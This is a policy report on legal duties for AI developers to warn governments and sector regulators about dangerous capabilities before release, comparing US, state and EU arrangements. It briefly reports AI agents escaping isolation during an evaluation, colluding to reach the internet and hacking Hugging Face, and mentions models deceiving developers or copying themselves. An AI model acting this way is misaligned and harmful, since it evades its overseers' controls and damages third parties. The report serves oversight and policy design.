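The administration does want to hear about accidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build an incident reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards).

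The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's topics as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. A recommendation to notify sector regulators would fit easily into the first two topics, but the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

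### California's SB 53

The state laws do bind developers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It mostly requires developers to publish information. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The statute counts making a model available to third parties as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release to partners who use the model to defend their own systems would therefore probably count as deployment.

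A published report is available to every regulator in the world, and no private notice reaches as many. But the developer can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model. If it does, even a bank supervisor who reads the report promptly learns about the capability on the same day as customers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This threshold is high for a sector regulator. A model that let criminals steal $20 million from each of several regional banks would worry any banking supervisor well before a single incident caused $1 billion in damage.

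The law also provides for two kinds of private report to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In one, a large developer must summarise any assessment of the catastrophic risks from its *internal* use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies often use a model themselves for weeks or months before releasing it, so the summary can reach the state before release. This is the only part of the Californian law that might work as an early warning, though largely by accident. The assessment concerns what could go wrong inside the company, such as a model escaping its controls, and a developer could omit what outsiders might do with the model once it is on sale.

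The other private report covers "critical safety incidents". A developer must report one within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to other state agencies or to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

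The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only other incidents are actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

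An incident in July 2026 showed what definitions like these can leave out. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model during an internal evaluation. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so a loss of control of this kind would not by itself be reportable under the Californian text, even though it revealed more about an unreleased model's cyber abilities than most test results do. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the case as evidence that information-sharing rules need to improve.

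### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and similar duties to publish. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

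A large developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must send the report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, including the New York operations of many foreign banks. It is the only sector regulator that any of these laws names as a recipient.

The choice has practical advantages. The department already requires the financial firms it supervises to report cyber incidents, also within 72 hours. If a model broke into a bank, the department could receive reports from both the developer and the bank in the same week, and staff could compare them. The new office can also make rules, and the act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

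But the department will act as a regulator of AI here. The new office deals with catastrophic risk in general, so it would receive reports about pathogens and power grids as well as banks, and it has no authority over hospitals or electricity. More importantly, the report is due after an incident, and the developer in the banking example has had a successful test but no incident. New York's financial regulator would learn of the test from the report the developer publishes on release. The arrangements for sharing New York's reports with other states raise questions of confidentiality but do not change when the reports are due.

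### The EU AI Act

Of the jurisdictions discussed here, only the EU legally requires developers to notify a public authority about a particular model at a point that is normally before release. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The provider must give notice within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of knowing that it will. Providers usually know in advance because training runs take a lot of planning. The duty also applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market.

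The weakness is that the provider only has to show that the model meets the test, which in most cases means giving an estimate of computing power. The Commission therefore learns from the notice that a very large model is coming, but not that the model can find flaws in every major operating system, which the developer may not know yet either. The Commission's guidelines also treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the updated Mythos Preview that completed the industrial "Cooling Tower" attack in May would probably not have required a new notice.

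Developers report on capabilities through the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which they can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a "Model Report" by the time they put the model on the market. With the office's agreement, a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier assessment, it must update the report before making the new version available.

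A Model Report is probably the most informative document any of these arrangements requires. It contains the developer's evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and the AI Office can ask questions about them. But a developer can comply by delivering the report on release day, which leaves defenders no time to use it before release.

Incident reports come even later. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Code sets deadlines based on the kind of harm.

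| Serious incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The national authorities in question are those that each country has appointed to enforce the AI Act. They sometimes include a financial supervisor. When a bank uses a high-risk AI system to decide who gets a loan, for instance, the national financial supervisor normally checks that the system complies. This role covers the bank's own use of AI, not a new model that could be used against the bank. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. It left the notification and incident duties for general-purpose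 models in place, and since August the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers promise of their own accord

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, and some have included promises to tell governments about dangerous models. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level. This is close to an early warning triggered by a model's capabilities, but the policy set no deadline and let Anthropic choose which body to notify. Anthropic rewrote the policy in early 2026, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what it would do today.

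The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework were more cautious. They said only that the company would aim to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The word "unmitigated" weakens this promise considerably, because the promise would not apply if DeepMind decided that its own safeguards had dealt with the risk. A bank supervisor might still want to know that the capability existed, since a rival's model could have it within months, with weaker safeguards.

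Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which commits the company to "halt further development" of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cyber risks, that level includes a model that can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. A halt would give defenders time if they knew about it, but the quoted passage doesn't commit OpenAI to telling them. A model somewhat below the Critical level could also cause trouble for a hospital or a small utility, whose systems are seldom well defended.

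At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed more broadly to giving trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", details that are too sensitive to publish. For the American companies, the home government is the US federal government. The commitment includes nothing directed at sector regulators.

Fortune describes OpenAI's framework as a voluntary commitment and notes that the EU Act makes having such a policy mandatory. California goes further and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under SB 53. If a developer promised in its framework to warn the Federal Reserve 30 days before releasing a model with certain cyber capabilities, the attorney general could in principle penalise it for failing to do so. This gives companies a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks. They can put more ambitious commitments in a separate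 policy, and Anthropic published a distinct compliance framework for the Californian law in December 2025. A company can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Who hears before release

| Arrangement | Binding on developers? | Trigger | Recipient | Before release? | Reaches a sector regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 framework | No | Advanced cyber capabilities | Federal government; Treasury, NSA and CISA lead the design | Yes, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Not named |
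| Clearinghouse for software flaws | No | Discovery of a flaw | Treasury, with NSA and CISA | Possibly | Not named |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Major new model | Commerce Department | Yes | No |
| White House Accord | No | Training and deployment | The company's board and auditors | Not applicable | No |
| SB 53 release report | Yes | Deployment | The public | Can be the same moment | Only as a reader |
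| SB 53 summaries of internal use | Yes | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | California Office of Emergency Services | Sometimes | No |
| SB 53 incident reports | Yes | Critical safety incident | California Office of Emergency Services | Usually not | Only if passed on |
| RAISE Act incident reports | Yes, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | New York Department of Financial Services | Usually not | Yes, for finance |
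| EU notification | Yes | Computing power | European Commission | Normally | No |
| EU Model Report | For signatories of the Code | Placing the model on the market | AI Office | Can be the same day | No |
| EU incident reports | Yes | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national AI authorities | Usually not | Not as such |
| Developers' own promises | Mostly not | Varies, often a capability level | Government bodies of the developer's choosing | Sometimes | Not named |

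None of these arrangements requires a developer to warn a sector regulator about a capability before release. New York requires a report to a sector regulator, but only after an incident. The EU requires advance notice, but the notice is about computing power and goes to the Commission. The voluntary American framework comes closest in substance, because officials can examine a dangerous capability before even the trusted partners have it, but a bank, health or energy regulator would depend on those officials to tell them about it.

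The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would fill part of the gap. It would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Those reports would go to the Commerce Department, so sector regulators would again depend on another part of government to inform them.

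## The case for notifying each sector's regulator directly

A direct duty would require the developer in the banking example to tell the banking supervisor what its model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. If the model could also take over industrial control equipment, the developer would have to tell the electricity regulator too. The case for making this a legal duty is that developers find out about a dangerous capability first, but other people suffer most of the harm. Sector regulators know which systems are fragile and can order firms to act, but voluntary warnings reach only the people the developer chooses.

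### Developers find out first

Developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. A developer can therefore know about a capability long before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July complicates this. According to Narayan, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity so that it could measure what its agents could do. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. It is unclear when OpenAI realised what had happened, and a duty to warn does not help with a capability that the developer has not noticed. Still, nobody was better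 placed to notice this one than the company running the test. Government testers sometimes find out early too, but in the United States and Britain they largely depend on developers for access.

### Other people bear the harm

If criminals use a model to empty bank accounts, the banks and their customers lose the money. An AI company that pays only part of the cost of an attack has too little reason to spend time and money preventing it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited Mythos Preview as evidence that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

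Developers do bear part of the consequences, through lawsuits, lost customers and political trouble, and Anthropic briefed officials about Mythos although no law required it to. But these incentives vary between companies. In November, Amodei wrote that even if most developers behave safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Incentives can also favour silence, since a developer that saw the US government block Anthropic's next models in June might decide it is safer to tell officials as little as possible.

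The argument so far supports any legal duty to warn, including a duty to warn a single government office. The case for warning sector regulators in particular depends on what they can add.

### What sector regulators can add

A banking supervisor, unlike most AI developers, is likely to know which small banks share a payment processor and which still run software that its maker no longer supports. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic implicitly accepts that such knowledge matters by recommending binding rules on how often operators of critical infrastructure must install patches, adjusted to each sector's constraints. A hospital can't take a ventilator offline as easily as an office can restart its laptops, so someone who understands hospitals has to decide how long a patch can wait.

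Some sector regulators can also give orders quickly. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued its first binding cybersecurity directive to pipeline operators within three weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. A second directive, in July, required specific protections. The commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation treats the directives as an example of the problems caused by acting late, because the agency wrote them in an emergency and had to keep revising them for two years. A regulator that heard about a capability before the first attack would have a better chance of getting its orders right.

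Notifying a sector's regulator is useful even though the flaws are rarely specific to one sector. Mythos Preview found flaws in operating systems and browsers, which a banking supervisor has no power to repair. But a patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it, and the supervisor can insist that it does.

A more serious difficulty is that many regulators have little power or desire to make companies act. The lead agencies for American infrastructure mostly work through voluntary partnerships. The federal banking agencies have strong powers, but Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, found that they had spent the year excluding agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from their guidance. Regulators may also lack staff who can interpret a developer's test results. The argument for direct notice is therefore strongest in banking and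 pipelines, where regulators can order companies to act on a warning, and weaker for a small water company, whose regulator might do little more than issue an advisory.

### Developers choose whom to warn

Anthropic chose who heard about Mythos Preview before its launch. Another company might have told nobody. In May, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked how robust voluntary agreements would be if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, not to share information relevant to national security (Senator Banks's office, 2026). In September, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

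A legal duty would still leave the developer some discretion, because it would have to judge which of its findings matter to which sector. A flaw in a common operating system affects banks, hospitals and arguably dairies. Congress could reduce this discretion by listing the recipients in advance, so that any model above a certain level of cyber capability would trigger the same notice to every regulator on the list. Sending the extra copies would take the developer little effort. But if every regulator receives the same notice, a central office could distribute it just as well.

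### Who has proposed it

None of the main American bills, open letters or company proposals of 2026 contains exactly this duty. Several contain parts of it.

The attorneys general of 26 states and territories made the most prominent appeal on behalf of the sectors at risk in a letter on 23 September to the Democratic and Republican leaders of both houses of Congress. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reports that New York's Letitia James led the group, which included a Republican. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". They cited the attack on Hugging Face and later admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their own agents had acted dangerously and unlawfully on the open web. Keith Ellison of Minnesota added that the government already regulates everything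 from aircraft to aspirin to protect public health (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists the group's five demands:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
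- experienced people making safety decisions free of the profit motive
- international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no override of state laws, and full power for state officials to enforce federal ones

Regulators could learn something useful from the testing or the public findings, but none of the demands would require developers to notify them. The letter is good evidence that state law enforcement officials see a threat to banks and infrastructure, but not that they want developers to notify regulators directly.

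Among the bills, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the timing closest to a duty to warn sector regulators before release. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy information about a model before deploying it, MeriTalk reported. The department is also the lead agency for electricity, so a part of the government that works with the power grid would receive the information before release. But the bill sets up a general evaluation programme, which would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

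Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is closer in content because it covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism. If the seven-day deadline also applies to capabilities, the department could receive notice months before a release, because the deadline would run from discovery.

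The most suitable recipients of a warning are the financial regulators covered by the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which U.S. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced in August. The bill would give duties on AI to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the federal financial regulators sit. It would require financial regulators to address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026). Regulators cannot address a capability that no developer has told them about.

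Other bills rely on testing or disclosure. A separate Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require the government to test the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary (Axios, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The FTC protects consumers and competition across the economy and does not supervise a particular sector.

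Anthropic's framework comes closest to serving the purpose of direct notice. It would have a national AI safety institute issue "capability guidance" to critical infrastructure sectors whenever models cross a threshold. A power company would hear about a new cyber capability, but from the government and on the government's schedule. Developers would report only serious incidents, to one agency, within 15 days. They would also have to publish a detailed document about a more capable model when they deploy it for general access, so a restricted release like Mythos Preview's would not trigger publication.

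### Shah's procedure for warning banks

In the Yale Journal on Regulation commentary on the bank meeting of 7 April, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that once officials know about a capability, giving banks an unrecorded warning leaves them legally exposed. Directors of companies registered in Delaware can be personally liable if they ignore a clear warning sign. Public companies must disclose material cyber risks to investors. The FTC can treat a firm's security as unreasonable in light of what the firm knew. If one of the banks at the meeting suffers a breach, a court may have to decide, without any official record, what its chief executive heard.

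The joint guidance that Shah wants from the Treasury, the banking agencies and CISA would have four parts:

1. It would set out the conditions that justify a meeting. These include a credible assessment that a model finds or exploits flaws far better than earlier ones, evidence that it has done so in software that supervised firms use, and a finding that normal supervisory channels are inadequate.
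2. It would name the institutions whose most senior executive must attend in person. At a minimum these are the systemically important banks and other financial institutions, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
3. The agencies would send attendees a written summary, which could remain confidential under the legal privilege for bank examinations.
4. Each organisation would pass the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response and take the findings into account in its regular cyber risk assessments.

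Agencies may prefer to leave no record, because litigants can obtain documents and because written statements limit what a supervisor can do later. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are already working out what the April meeting required of the banks, without any input from the agencies. This reply is persuasive in the case of banks, but it is less clear how the agencies would make the head of a hospital chain attend such a meeting, because none of them supervises hospitals.

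The procedure imposes duties on the agencies and the firms they summon but not on developers, so it could complement a duty to warn but not replace one. To judge whether Shah's conditions for a meeting are met, officials need to know how the model compares with earlier ones and which software it has broken into. A law on direct notice could require developers to tell them.

### Precedents for direct notice

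Governments already require companies to notify authorities about trouble in banking, pipelines and medicines.

| US rule | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Before or after harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank incident rule (2021) | Banks | Their main federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | After the incident, though sometimes before customers suffer |
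| Pipeline directives (2021) | Operators of critical pipelines | CISA | Originally 12 hours after identifying an incident, later 24 | After |
| Drug supply notices | Makers of certain important medicines | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Six months ahead, or as soon as practicable | Normally before |

The banking rule grew out of years of informal and inconsistent reporting, which Shah takes as a sign that informal arrangements eventually need written rules. It covers computer incidents that have materially disrupted a bank's operations or are reasonably likely to. Companies that provide certain services to banks must also tell affected banks as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. Financial regulators can therefore impose notice duties on suppliers as well as banks, but the duty begins only once something has gone wrong with a computer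 system, so a successful test in a developer's laboratory would not trigger it.

The pipeline directives are a weaker precedent for direct notice than they first appear, because the TSA, the sector's regulator, wrote them but told operators to report to CISA. Supporters of a central office could reasonably cite them as support for their own position.

The closest match is the drug rule in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires makers of life-supporting and certain other important medicines to warn the FDA about manufacturing interruptions that are likely to disrupt supply. The FDA cannot force a company to keep making a drug, but it can use the time to speed up its review of a competitor's product and to alert doctors and pharmacists. An early warning duty for AI would work the same way. The developer would notify the sector regulator before any harm occurred, but would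 still decide whether to release the model.

The drug rule has weaknesses that a duty on AI developers might share. Factories fail unexpectedly, so the law accepts some notices up to five business days after an interruption begins, and a developer that discovers a capability late would need similar leeway. If a company fails to give notice, the main sanction is a letter that the FDA publishes. The comparison is also limited because drug makers already deal with the FDA constantly, while an AI developer may never have dealt with the Federal Reserve. A leaked notice about a model's abilities could also help an attacker break into a bank, which advance news of a drug shortage could not.

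### Is notice enough?

An early warning duty gives a regulator no power to stop the sale of a dangerous model, even if it learns of the sale days in advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, offers a stronger alternative for critics who find this too weak. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human involvement, and a slower pace of progress across the industry.

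According to Stanton, developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would then test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its commercial release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary decisions. In June, Amodei had compared this approach to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

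A power to block releases would deal with the model due on sale on Friday, but notice would still be needed because governments are likely to reserve that power for extreme cases. A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would allow blocking only above the level of harm that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A string of thefts from regional banks could fall below that level. A duty to warn could apply at a much lower level of harm because it burdens the developer far less than a blocked release.

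Blocking a model also does not by itself fix the weaknesses it could exploit. If nobody tells banks why the government blocked it, they may waste the months before rivals catch up, and a foreign developer beyond the government's reach may then release a similar model. Amodei proposes that companies share sensitive information about risks and incidents with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". That wording leaves open whether a bank or energy regulator would receive the information.

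A blocking power carries its own risks. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators objected in August to restrictions based on unpublished requirements. They warned that developers might delay deployment and customers might avoid American models if officials could suspend one without notice, as they had suspended Anthropic's in June. The defined process Amodei called for would address part of that complaint. A duty only to warn would largely avoid it, provided officials did not treat each warning as a reason to suspend the model.

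The politics are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed. Even so, proposals to let the government stop a release have advanced further in Congress than proposals for direct notice. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted such a power. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and it also contains an emergency authority, according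 to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

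## The case for one central office that passes warnings on

A model that can break into a common operating system threatens banks, hospitals and power companies at once. Under a direct duty, its developer would have to notify the regulators of all three. Alternatively, the developer could send one report to a central office, whose staff would decide who else needs to see it. O'Brien and colleagues designed such an office in a 2024 paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Kraprayoon and colleagues condensed the plan into a memo to Congress for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation.

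### What was missing in 2024

O'Brien and colleagues found four gaps in how the US government learned about dangerous capabilities, which they called the evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence gaps.

Tests were unreliable, and nobody had settled which results should alarm a government. O'Brien and colleagues left most of this problem to others.

The reporting gap existed because people had reasons to keep quiet. Companies feared leaks of trade secrets. A tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information risked criminal penalties. Confirming a capability could also be a crime if it meant making an illegal drug to check that the model's design worked. Employees had no whistleblower protection, and independent researchers had no obvious office to write to.

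The coordination gap affected reports that did arrive. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to send certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau had neither the job nor the resources to share them with other agencies.

CISA could take on AI-assisted hacking, but no agency was clearly responsible for defending against some other dangers, such as a model that deceives people or escapes human control.

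President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 widened the coordination gap. It removed the duty to report to the bureau, the legal definition of the models covered, and the instructions to several departments to build tests. The rest of the plan survives, largely because O'Brien and colleagues had never trusted the order as a basis for it. They asked Congress for a permanent reporting duty because the order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Without such a duty, Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed falling back on voluntary reporting, under written agreements in which agencies would promise how they would use and protect the information.

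### From finder to defender

The finder, usually the developer, makes the initial report. Kraprayoon and colleagues would make reporting compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would let officials change that threshold as technology changed. The finder fills in a standard form that identifies the model, lists every dangerous-capability test and its result, states the computing power used and describes the safeguards. The form leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which would be valuable to a thief. Developers that failed to report would face penalties. A contracted tester or an employee could also report directly to the government if the company did not.

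The form goes to the coordinator, whose staff check what kind of capability it describes and how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a method that CISA uses for software flaws, which ends in a decision such as "track", "attend" or "act". They admit that labels such as "high" impact need agreed numbers, since one official might take "high" to mean ten deaths and another a thousand.

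The coordinator then simultaneously sends noteworthy reports to a working group of defenders. The group's lead agency verifies the capability and organises a response. If the threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council take over.

### Where a bank or hospital regulator fits in

The working groups follow types of risk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest six, with tentative members.

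| Risk | Suggested lead | Other members closest to a sector |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | CISA | Treasury and Energy Department offices for infrastructure cybersecurity |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, National Institutes of Health |
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Homeland Security's office for weapons of mass destruction |
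| Deception and political manipulation | CISA | Federal Election Commission, Federal Trade Commission |
| Loss of control | The coordinator itself | Two Treasury offices |

In the banking example, the warning would go to the cyber group. The Treasury is in that group as the lead agency for finance, but the Federal Reserve is not, so it would learn of the warning only if the Treasury or another member told it. The cyber group's list includes no health agency at all, although hackers often target hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the biological group, but that group's suggested members do not include the Food and Drug Administration.

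Grouping agencies by risk makes sense for verifying a report, because biologists are the people who can tell whether a model can design pathogens, whichever sector would suffer. But a sector regulator needs to know what the capability means for the firms it supervises, and under this plan it gets that information third-hand. The coordinator could easily fix this by adding regulators to each group's mailing list. O'Brien and colleagues leave the final membership to the president or Congress.

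### The two scenarios

In their cyber scenario, a developer's warning reaches CISA, as lead of the cyber group, a year before a hostile state attacks critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result with its own testing. The scenario assumes that Congress has paid for government testers. The lead agencies for individual sectors appear only in the longer-term response, when they help use the model to find flaws to patch. Policymakers also require developers to protect their models against theft.

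This order of events does little harm when defenders have a whole year, but they may have less. If rivals match Mythos as soon as Anthropic predicted, a warning that spends a few weeks inside the government could use up a noticeable share of the lead time.

In the biological scenario, each new version of a design tool for scientists produces a larger share of virus designs that would work, and some of them could get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. Academic researchers hired to test the tool before release discover the problem and tell the company, which must tell the coordinator. If the company doesn't, the researchers can report the problem themselves.

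The coordinator passes the report to the biological group. The group's lead agency confirms the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and brings in public health and non-proliferation officials to assess the danger. Over the following months, the agencies ask the developer to restrict the tool to people with a legitimate reason to use it. The agencies also work with DNA suppliers on screening that does not depend on resemblance to known pathogens, and explore whether the tool could speed up vaccine design. No hospital regulator takes part, although hospitals would treat the first patients if these measures failed.

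### Staff, money and a home

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would initially cost about $8 million a year, adapting figures from CISA's budget for managing software vulnerabilities. Of that, $6 million would cover salaries and other costs for 15 staff, $1.5 million would go to technology, $300,000 to outreach and $200,000 to training.

They expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from a few companies, each testing roughly every quarter for several kinds of capability. At 1,000 reports, the office would handle about 67 per employee and spend $8,000 per report. That looks manageable, particularly since reports from known developers and testers could carry an electronic signature that moved them up the queue.

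However, the estimate was for a small first version. In 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues were not immediately concerned that existing models could meaningfully help anyone threaten national security. They compared the office to a fire alarm for sudden jumps in capability, and wanted it to move to continuous monitoring once there was stronger evidence of danger. Mythos Preview provided that evidence, so $8 million is probably too little now. Several of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed had also warned that small improvements add up. An office that watched only for big jumps might miss a model like the updated Mythos Preview, which completed the "Cooling Tower" attack in May 2026.

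The paper identifies no obvious place for the office, while the memo places it in the Bureau of Industry and Security. Events since 2024 have made most of the possible locations more difficult.

| Candidate | Main attraction in 2024 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received capability reports | Administers export controls, which the government used to block Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
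| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | AI expertise; not a regulator | Has only a consulting role in the 2026 framework |
| CISA | Already shares cyber threats with lead agencies and companies | Has lost more than a third of its staff |
| Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | Classified testing facilities at national laboratories | Much smaller than the others |

The bureau's problem is the most serious for an early warning system, because developers would be reporting dangerous capabilities to the agency that runs the controls most likely to stop their sales. CAISI would be less threatening to developers, and it already tests models before release. It therefore now looks like the better choice, if Congress gives it the staff and authority to pass reports on.

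### Why have one address?

The strongest practical reason for a central office is that people who discover a capability often do not know whom to tell. A large developer can hire lawyers to work out which regulators oversee hospital software, but an academic cannot. A central office can also take reports of dangers that belong to no sector. If a model learned to copy itself to other computers, for example, no banking or health regulator would clearly be responsible for the report, so the central office would handle it until somebody better placed took over.

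Common forms are useful too, because a central office could ask every developer for the same information and compare the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a central office would let companies maintain one government relationship instead of many. This would spare companies work mostly after they give notice, when ten regulators might otherwise each send their own questions. Federal precedents for central intake include the National Counterterrorism Center and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that collects reports on suspicious transactions.

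### Delay, theft and missed warnings

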